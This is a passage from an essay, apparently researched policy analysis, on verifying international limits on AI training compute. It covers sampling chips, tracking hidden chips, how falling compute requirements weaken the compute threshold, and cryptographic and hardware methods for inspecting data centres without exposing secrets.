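A developer could also misreport where one run ends and the next begins. Shavit gives the example of a long, forbidden run declared as many short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. One remedy would be to make every run start from random weights that an inspector could later check. Counting computation is more complicated than counting chips because the number of operations in a "run" depends partly on where the developer says it starts and ends.

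Inspectors also have to catch a violation early. Once a forbidden training run has finished, the model is a file that people can copy without detection and run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inspectors who missed the training would have to search for copies of that file, which is at least as hard as looking for vials of a pathogen.

### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that they have a complete list of chips, that 1% of those chips took part in a forbidden run, and that every chip keeps an honest record of its work. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being innocent, so the chance that 459 of them are all innocent is 0.99<sup>459</sup>, or just under 1%. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is therefore:

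1 − 0.99<sup>459</sup> ≈ 0.99

Inspectors need more checks to catch a run of a given size when a country has more chips, because the run uses a smaller share of them. To have a 99% chance of catching a run on 1,000 chips, inspectors would need 459 checks if the country had 100,000 chips, about 4,600 if it had a million and about 46,000 if it had ten million.

Shavit made a more detailed estimate in 2023 for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its completion. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That is far fewer than the 1,200 or so inspectors that 10,000 American biological sites would need, though the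 number of checks would grow in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

The calculation fails if the forbidden run used chips missing from the list. Inspectors would then have no chance of finding a chip used in the run, even if they checked every one listed. As with visits to biological sites, more sampling cannot make up for gaps in the list.

A government that hides some chips might still have to use some declared ones for a forbidden run. Suppose the run needs 10,000 chips and the government has declared a million, of which inspectors check 459. If all 10,000 come from the declared stock, the chance of detection is 99%. The chance falls to 37% if the government has 9,000 hidden chips and takes only 1,000 from the declared stock, and to zero if it has 10,000 hidden chips.

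### Finding the chips that are missing

A chip inventory has an advantage over a list of biological sites because it can start at the factory. Shavit proposes that monitors count the chips coming out of each advanced plant and follow them through cutting, packaging and sale to their final owner. If any chips disappeared, the last known holder would be responsible. An international directory would list each chip's owner, and governments would update it whenever somebody resold or destroyed a chip.

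Monitors could then estimate how many chips they had missed. If factories had made five million chips, and inspectors had located 4.9 million and confirmed the destruction of another 50,000, then 50,000 would be unaccounted for. This resembles UNSCOM's accounting for growth media in Iraq. The count would not show where the missing chips were, but Mahley had no comparable way to estimate how many biological sites a government had left off its list. The method would require confidence that no country had a secret chip factory. Shavit suggests watching sales of the specialised machines that such a factory would need.

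Present arrangements fall well short of this. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit thought governments might be unable to locate many of them. Ansari finds that American export controls depend on being able to verify who is using a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but provide no way to do either. Counting smuggled chips reliably would require this missing tracking. Current and recent rules on AI training in Europe and the United States have also relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

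Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by searching for existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They doubt voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they could count them and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access, since it needs no new technology.

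The search would have to be very thorough. Suppose a million H100s exist and inspectors have located 99% of them. If one government held all the remaining 10,000, it could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take nearly four months, so a higher limit would give investigators more time to find the chips.

Shavit expects older untracked chips to matter less as newer ones become faster. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. Which view is right depends on the aim of the agreement. If governments want only to monitor the largest training runs of the day, old chips will matter less over time. If they want to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, 10,000 hidden chips will be just as dangerous after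 the world has made ten million more, and better algorithms could make them more dangerous.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with undeclared facilities. Baker explains that the IAEA now looks for them partly with tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites that it lacks. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same help. A rational cheat would choose the route least likely to be detected, so excellent records on known chips would do little to deter a government with enough hidden ones. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government data centres probably did not yet exist, but warned that this could change as governments recognised the strategic importance of advanced AI.

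## How long computing power remains a good proxy

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a count of chips becomes a weaker guide to capabilities over time. This threatens the fourth premise, that training compute tracks dangerous capabilities closely enough and for long enough to be worth checking. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and it must be impossible to train a dangerous model below the limit.

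Several trends are eroding these conditions. If these trends go far enough, a dangerous AI project could become about as hard to find as a biological weapons laboratory that fits in a single room.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through both better algorithms and better training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, does much better than the company's older GPT-3 on a test of knowledge in many subjects, although both took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, infers from this case in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of two to five each year.

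Broader estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The lowest well-known estimate, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others, is about 3× a year, meaning that each year a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to get the same performance. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the study's data ran from 2012 to 2023 and that it concentrated on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The estimate therefore leaves out gains from later stages of training. It also rests on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The Epoch AI article, whose author worked on the study, concedes that this assumption is false and could have distorted the result a good deal.

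Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6× a year. They used results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, and did so with a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The value of *k*, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. The weak point is *k*, which is based on only 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama. One family implies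 that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year, another 5 and the last 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

The highest figures, 16× and 60× a year, are MIRI's. They measure "catch-up", which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each score, MIRI's researcher used data from 2023 to 2025 to fit a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line falls 16× a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgement falls about 60×. The results for individual scores ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×, which a critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* took as a sign that the method was unreliable. But when the two compared forecasts for one level of ability, the critic still expected the requirement to fall about 13× over the following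 year. The researcher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

Catch-up is the most relevant measure for an inspectorate, which needs to know how soon others could reproduce a known dangerous capability with fewer chips. Those trying to do so would use every available shortcut, including learning from existing models, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones. But the catch-up figures are probably somewhat too high. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and some newer models need less training compute because they use more when they run. Epoch AI's author guesses that catch-up progress is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

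If the computing power needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log 10 / log *r* years to fall tenfold. The table applies this formula to a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

| Yearly fall | Years until it needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Years until it needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16× | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

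The last column matters because the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two years. At 3× a year, their owner could begin to reproduce a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today in about four years. At 60× a year, the owner could begin in a little over one year.

### Whether small developers gain as much

The table assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that they do not. The 2024 study had implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. When they added other researchers' estimates for the innovations they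 had not tested, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

They then compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a gain of about 3,360 times, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. For a tiny training run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, progress over a decade might have been only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in chips over the same time.

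If this pattern holds, the compute needed for a dangerous capability should fall more slowly as it approaches the amount a small group can afford. The 16 permitted chips would then stay harmless for longer than the table suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms are useless until a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, even AI systems that invented much better algorithms could not make a small cluster much more dangerous.

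Designing a treaty around this finding would be risky. The experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the conclusions about the largest models depend on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and did not cover innovations after 2023. A writer at Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than better use of scale does.

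### Capability that comes after the main training run

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful methods more likely. Developers use it to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, although the models cost much more to run.

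Reinforcement learning is still training, so a rule can count the compute it uses. But according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can greatly improve its performance while using very little compute. A developer could therefore take a model trained below the threshold and, with a small amount of further training, match the performance that previously required a much larger run.

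A training threshold does not count the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model. A user can spend more compute on inference by letting a model reason for longer, asking it for many answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to tools and letting it work through a long task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the training thresholds in European, American and British policy all ignore inference. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that can spend more compute on each answer. No experiment has established this hundredfold difference.

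Barnett notes that heavy use of a model may also require a large cluster. If a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on thousands of chips, monitors could still find it, but they would have to watch for large-scale use as well as training. This would help less if the dangerous task were cheap. The MIRI post mentions research in which language models developed working software attacks for about $24 each.

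Monitoring use is also much harder. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and found that companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. But none was adequate against a capable government running the model itself.

### Training spread over several sites

During a training run, chips have to keep combining the changes each has made to the model's weights. This favours putting the chips in one building with very fast connections. Researchers at leading companies and smaller groups are publishing methods that let distant clusters of chips exchange less data. Reinforcement learning also suits dispersed training because it requires fewer exchanges between machines.

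Dispersal breaks up the large, power-hungry site that makes a frontier training run easy to notice, but the model still needs as much total compute. Barnett worries that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to require monitoring.

Falling compute requirements bring that point closer. About 3,200 H100s, or 200 groups of 16, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year if they ran at full speed and lost no time to communication. Once the same capability needs only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 20 groups are enough. Recruiting 200 owners to a forbidden project without anyone reporting it would be difficult, but recruiting 20 would be much easier.

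Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Lowering the maximum size would make tracking more intrusive, and he warns that a competent adversary might evade the internet checks. Ansari reports that software for recognising AI training from a computer's activity becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud companies, so it would not solve the problem either.

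### Small models taught by large ones

A developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took only 3% as much compute to train. Like most published figures for distilled models, the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

Distillation makes training compute a poor measure of what a small model can do, but it requires someone to have trained a large model first. Epoch AI explains that if the largest run so far used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distillation can reproduce the resulting model's abilities with less compute but cannot produce abilities beyond them. Monitors who watched the largest runs would therefore still see a new capability when it first appeared, but they would be much less likely to see it spread.

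How fast it spreads depends partly on who can use the teacher model. A company can refuse access to its model, and MIRI's researcher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI at first put the average gap on its index of general ability at three months, and has since measured an average of four months for the period from January 2026. The gap is larger in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities, as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests may understate the gap by almost half. The companies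 that host open models for private testing may run them badly, which could account for some of that difference.

These gaps measure how long only the companies that first developed a capability have it. They do not show that a small group could train an equivalent model a few months later, since the developer of an open-weight model may also have used a large cluster. But once the weights are public, a small group can use that model instead of training its own.

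### Copies

A threshold on training compute is no further help once a model has been trained, because a few chips can run a copy of a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train.

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves the model at many intermediate stages, so even an honest government that wanted to destroy a dangerous model it had trained could not prove that it had deleted every copy. The United States had similar trouble after 1969 convincing Moscow that it had closed its biological weapons programme.

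A copied model could also speed up the other trends. Barnett is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, because they could find better algorithms while running on a small cluster, without another large training run.

### Why compute may still be worth checking

New AI capabilities still tend to appear first in the largest training runs, and mostly become achievable with less computing power only afterwards. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. The scale effect and the limits of distillation help to explain why the leading developers need so much compute.

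This is a good argument for watching the frontier, but even if it is right, older capabilities will escape monitoring. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1× a year, according to figures Gundlach and colleagues cite. If the compute needed for a fixed capability also falls 3× a year, the fraction of a frontier run needed to reach that capability shrinks about twelvefold annually. After two years, a model that once required the largest training run in the world would need less than 1% of the compute used in the current largest run. Monitors who watched only frontier runs would miss it, even if it was just as dangerous as before.

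Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. With compute requirements falling 3× a year, the draft treaty's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Each cut would bring in more universities, hospitals and small companies with lawful reasons to own a few chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids this by covering only activities that use thousands of chips for months, so that smaller users are left alone. A regime that kept lowering its threshold would lose that advantage and face the problem Mahley described in biology, a long and changing list of mostly innocent sites. Barnett thinks checking compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

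Some experts want to raise the threshold instead. Ansari's paper on hardware reports a proposal to move the European Union's from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because frontier models have grown so much. As with hidden chips, the right number depends on whether the aim is to watch the largest models of the day or to keep a particular capability out of reach. Negotiators would have to settle the aim before they could agree on how to update the number.

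Countries would also have to agree quickly. Mahley doubted that technical criteria for biology could stay valid long enough for countries to ratify them, and a compute threshold could have the same problem. The biological protocol could not have taken effect until at least two years after it opened for signature. In two years, a compute requirement would fall ninefold if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, and 36-fold if it fell by a factor of 6. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to change its threshold without a new round of ratification.

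A strict limit on compute might keep it a good proxy for longer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that restricting compute could slow algorithmic progress, because developers need large runs both to benefit from some innovations and to discover which ones work. This would help a treaty that capped training, but not an agreement that only required governments to declare large runs, since developers could go on making them. Barnett expects that even with a cap, governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

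Daley makes a more modest case for checking compute, which is that it can provide warning. He describes warning as a weaker bargain than a cap, but one that still makes surprises less damaging. A large run uses chips and power for long enough to produce evidence before the model is finished. That evidence could give a rival government a few months to prepare, which could be valuable even if the same capability became cheap two years later. Warning would not keep the capability rare, and it works only if monitors notice the run while it is under way. As Daley points out, finding out after someone has copied the model is too late to count as warning.

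An agreement of this kind should probably have a fixed term, with frequent reviews of what it monitors. Daley himself expects the target of monitoring to change with the technology. Nobody can set the right expiry date in advance. Barnett warns that governments may recognise only in hindsight when small clusters became dangerous. The reviews would therefore need evidence about what models trained with modest compute can do.

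The proxy's short useful life also affects which checks are worth waiting for. Ansari's hardware paper cites an estimate that chips able to report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even at the fastest, that is five and a half years, during which a compute requirement that fell 3× a year would shrink about 400-fold. A time-limited agreement would have to begin with existing methods, such as counting chips and inspecting known data centres, and add better ones if they arrived in time.

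## Monitoring AI computing without exposing secrets

Inspectors who count chips and enter data centres will also see things unrelated to the agreement. The fifth premise of the argument for compute is that they can check chips without exposing more secrets than states will accept. Governments never agreed on a way to do this for routine visits to biological sites. AI developers have at least as much to hide, but most of it is digital, which gives the designers of an inspection system some options that were not available for inspecting fermenters.

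### What a monitor could learn

A developer's most valuable secret is probably its model's weights. As with a drug company's best bacterial strain, anyone who copies them has the product without having to develop it. Training methods are also valuable. To check that a training run had stayed below a threshold, Daley says, a monitor might ask for the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, their network traffic and the training workload itself. Together, these would show how a leading laboratory organises its training.

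The same records could also expose state secrets, such as which clusters do military or intelligence work, how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and where shortages would hold it back. Even routine reports on total chip use may, over time, reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine such records with satellite images, hiring and publications. It can also store them and analyse them again with better software, so a government deciding what to hand over has to guess what future AI systems will be able to infer.

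An inspection can leak a small secret more easily than a large one. A trillion-weight model stored in a two-terabyte file takes up 16 trillion bits. If inspectors can receive only one of four answers to each question, they learn at most two bits per question. A million questions a year would then give them at most two million bits, about one eight-millionth of the file. Limiting the answers this way therefore protects weights very well. It does much less to protect short secrets, such as whether a certain cluster works for the navy, which takes a single bit, or a useful training trick, which may fit in a sentence.

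### Checks that hide most of what they check

Researchers have proposed several ways to let inspectors reach a conclusion without seeing the material behind it.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The result of a program that both sides have reviewed | The model and the inspectors' test questions | Trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer |
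| Power and network meters | Energy use and data flow over time | The content of the computation | Meters that nobody can secretly alter |
| Jointly secured data centre | Agreed facts about work done there | The details of that work | Both sides guarding the building |
| Random re-runs in a sealed facility | Whether sampled work matches its record and the rules | The data, the weights and the code | Complete records and a facility that does not leak |
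| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular claim about a run is true | Everything else about the run | Proofs that are cheap enough for very large runs |

Confidential computing uses a feature of recent chips to seal off a program and its data while the program runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that a developer could supply a model and an evaluator a set of tests, and neither would learn anything about the other's material except the final result.

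*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a version in which an AI auditor works inside such a sealed environment. It looks at evidence from the inspected company and answers each question with true, false, unsure or error. It also writes a detailed account of its findings and reasoning, encrypted so that only the company can read it. The company could later produce this account in court to challenge a wrong verdict, which would partly meet Mahley's objection about false accusations.

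How much a short verdict tells a government depends on the test behind it. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes publishing an auditor's verdicts but not the code it examined, gives two examples. A proof checker may establish that a program has a certain property, under stated assumptions. A fuzzing test, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to try to make it fail, shows only that no failure appeared during that trial. Both might produce a "pass", but a government should not treat them as equally strong evidence.

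Meters reveal less because they measure from outside. This helps when the host is worried about spying, but it also leaves inspectors with more doubt. Ansari notes that no published study reports how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

The more ambitious proposals rely on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. A developer who gives inspectors a hash therefore cannot later swap the file without them noticing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many values into one. The developer can later reveal a single value and prove that it belonged to the original set, without revealing the others.

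Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, builds a whole inspection system around this idea:

1. Simple devices on the network cables capture evidence of the work the chips do.
2. The inspecting side receives signed hashes of this evidence, while the developer keeps the evidence itself.
3. The inspecting side later chooses some of the records at random.
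4. The developer enters those records into a sealed facility with no outside connection, where several machines repeat the work and compare the results.
5. The facility releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Neither country would have to trust chips made by the other, because machines from different sources would have to produce matching results.

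*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the first two steps but leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the recorded work was allowed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* focuses instead on the information a cheating developer would have to send out of the building. All traffic would pass through a device that records hashes, and the developer would have to show that randomly chosen outputs match what a permitted computation would produce. Any part of an output that the permitted computation cannot predict might be a hidden message.

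A rough calculation shows how this limits a cheat. If the permitted computation gives an output token (a fragment of text) a probability of *p*, the token can carry at most −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of unexplained information. Suppose a cluster produces a million tokens a second and holds a two-terabyte file of weights from a secret training run. Smuggling out the whole file would take about six months if *p* is 0.5 and about 35 years if *p* is 0.99. The cheat could still use the model inside the cluster and smuggle out short results, such as a better training method.

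Hashes would also make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating, because a developer that can answer a challenge without exposing its data has fewer excuses than a drug company under managed access. In the earlier example, where innocent companies refused 80% of the time, a refusal raised the estimated chance of cheating from 20% to only 22%. If honest developers refused only 1% of the time, a refusal would raise it from 20% to 96%.

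Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to show the records to any outside machine. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, also June 2026) proposes that a developer publish hashes of its training data, starting weights and model design before a run begins. During the run, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and outside devices would record hashes of the messages between machines. An auditor could then pick a step, and the developer would repeat it on its own chips and prove that the result matched all the hashes. The same method could show that the run had stayed below a compute threshold.

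Even a proof system reveals some information when it operates. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, lists exactly what its users and the public would learn. The list includes a public log of outages and the length of a model's hidden reasoning, which the services already disclose. It deliberately excludes the total number of requests, which a competitor might use to estimate the size of the business. An inspection agreement would need a similar list, but a state might draw it up differently. It might exclude the outage log, for example, since outages are one of the things Daley thinks could expose weaknesses in a country's computing base.

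### How ready the tools are

Experts disagree widely about whether checks built into hardware could work between rival states. Estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars for production at scale to "total impossibility". Part of the difficulty is that a government can attack a chip for years in a building it controls, while a company that wants to pass a commercial audit has limited time and skill to do so.

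Confidential computing already exists, but it is weakest against this kind of opponent. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, notes that it typically offers little protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It also usually cannot handle training or running the largest models, and it requires trust in whoever designed the chip and manages its encryption keys. China would have to believe that an American chip company had left no back door for American intelligence, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

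Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include meters inside chips that would count arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and software can access them. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

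Zero-knowledge proofs have the widest gap between what they could do and what they can do in practice. An earlier estimate was that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think their design would add only about 2–10%, because it proves selected steps instead of repeating the whole run inside the proof system. Most of the extra cost comes from making chips add numbers in a fixed order. Computers round off as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different answer, and the hashes then don't match.

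Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose chips. They have not measured the cost of the full system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the pre-training of "dense" models, which use all their parts on every input. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parts at a time. They say these could be added without a redesign. But reinforcement learning and dispersed training are two of the trends that weaken compute as a proxy. If a compute requirement fell 3× a year, it would also be 27 times smaller after 36 months.

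Cankaya aims for something much faster, using ordinary parts that engineers could fit to existing data centres in weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally under 1%. These are targets for a system that nobody has built, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the draft. Cryptography may keep inspectors from reading the data, but they would still need to be on site to watch who enters the data centre and what those people touch, check the cabling and inspect a sample of the devices.

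### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more doubtful because he thinks better monitoring can set off a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Officials and politicians in the other country, whose consent the agreement needs, cite this doubt and demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

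Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure is one part of this loop, and Daley adds that AI and domestic politics keep changing that trade-off. Better software for analysing the data raises the reassurance *R*(*a*), but it also raises the harm *E*(*a*) because it can infer more secrets from the same records. An improvement that made cheating easier to spot could therefore leave no acceptable level of access where there had been one before. Critics at home may also raise the required reassurance *R*\* at any time.

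*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power meters would limit hidden computing much more tightly if inspectors could also re-run the declared work and read the data it used, which no verifier can do today. Using the meters would therefore give inspectors a reason to ask for that data, even though the meters themselves seem safe because they reveal so little.

False alarms could also drive the loop. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it checked two million a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce about 730 false alarms a year. A stray chip fault can look the same as an attempt to cheat. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while dismissing them all as faults would give a cheat an excuse. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical errors first and to agree on a series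 of steps, each revealing a little more, that would end in a finding of either error or malice. With about 700 such inquiries a year, the early steps would have to settle nearly all of them to limit how much is revealed.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The agreement would state in advance what each channel could leak. Testers would then try to extract more by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Intelligence agencies could also still draw conclusions from other sources, whatever the agreement promises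 about the official channels.

The loop need not happen every time. Hashes weaken its first link because inspectors can ask for more random checks without seeing much more of the underlying data. This works best for narrow questions, such as whether a run exceeded a threshold. Cankaya thinks totals of that kind would not be enough to catch secret development or use, and wants evidence that identifies every piece of work a model does. Some rules in the working paper would ban particular uses of a permitted model, so a person or a program would have to examine customers' requests.

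The fourth and fifth premises are therefore in tension. As training compute becomes a poorer guide to danger, monitoring under an agreement would have to cover more of what models do after training. Records of that activity contain more secrets, including those of hospitals, banks and armies that never trained a model.

### Three inspections or seven

No verification system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Verification is adequate if it leaves no more than that. Daley takes this idea from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, which by his summary shows that the quality of the instruments does not determine what counts as adequate. Evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, and politicians choose within it.

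His example is the test-ban dispute of 1963, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but the visit would also give them a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording. Instead of a comprehensive ban, they signed a treaty later that year that left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection.

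As a hypothetical example, suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a government carried out one secret test a year for five years. Three visits a year would give inspectors about a 20% chance of inspecting at least one of the tests, and seven would give them about 41%. Better seismometers would raise both figures by ruling out more earthquakes. A president would still have to judge whether 20% was enough, which depends on how much harm five secret tests would do and how much the other side would fear being caught.

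An AI agreement would raise several questions of the same sort. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run the system must detect, how likely detection must be, and how soon it must come. They would also need a rule for adding up the computing in a run spread over several sites. Arms control agreements differ in more than the number of visits. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish disarmament research centre, scored 31 of them on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent they are and whether inspections happen automatically. A country could give way on one feature and hold firm on another, which leaves more room for compromise than a dispute over a single number.

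Daley thinks shared testing should begin before governments commit to positions. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would need much shorter cycles. Companies, government agencies and independent scientists could start with separate national trials of what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want the technology to exist before negotiations begin, and cite the BWC as the exception among major agreements because it has no verification. The VEREX study did come before the protocol talks, but it left little evidence of how often inspectors would recognise hidden weapons work. Trials that measured this for AI would at least give politicians a common set of error rates to debate.

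### What AI companies will accept

AI companies have so far been publicly more open to outside scrutiny than the drug industry was in 2001. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, accepted investigations prompted by evidence but opposed visits to companies that nobody had accused. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting embedded outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is close to a permanent visit of that kind.

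Some AI companies also have commercial reasons to build verification tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has promised a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. Customers could confirm that they were getting the model that outsiders had tested, and the company could detect tampering by its own staff. Drug companies saw few such benefits in the biological protocol. But a signature on a model's outputs would not reveal a secret training run in another building, so companies could adopt this tool widely without making a limit on training much easier to verify.

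*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes AI companies as reluctant to give auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private information. It suggests that auditors with more data or computing power may sometimes need less access. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that outside evaluators often see little of how companies develop their models.

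Unlike a foreign inspector, an embedded evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement that a court in the same country will enforce. An inspector may report to a government that would like to steal the weights, and Cankaya's design assumes that the inspecting country is trying to do so. But an embedded evaluator's reports would not satisfy a suspicious rival. Cankaya also assumes that a cheating government may be working with all of its companies, in which case other countries would trust a domestic evaluator's clean report about as much as a yearly declaration under the BWC.

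*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study of who carries out inspections under arms control agreements, recommends starting with bilateral oversight between governments and laboratories while preparing multilateral institutions for later. This order seems sensible because companies and evaluators would learn which records are enough to answer a question and which reveal too much, and a foreign inspectorate could then use the methods that had leaked the least information.

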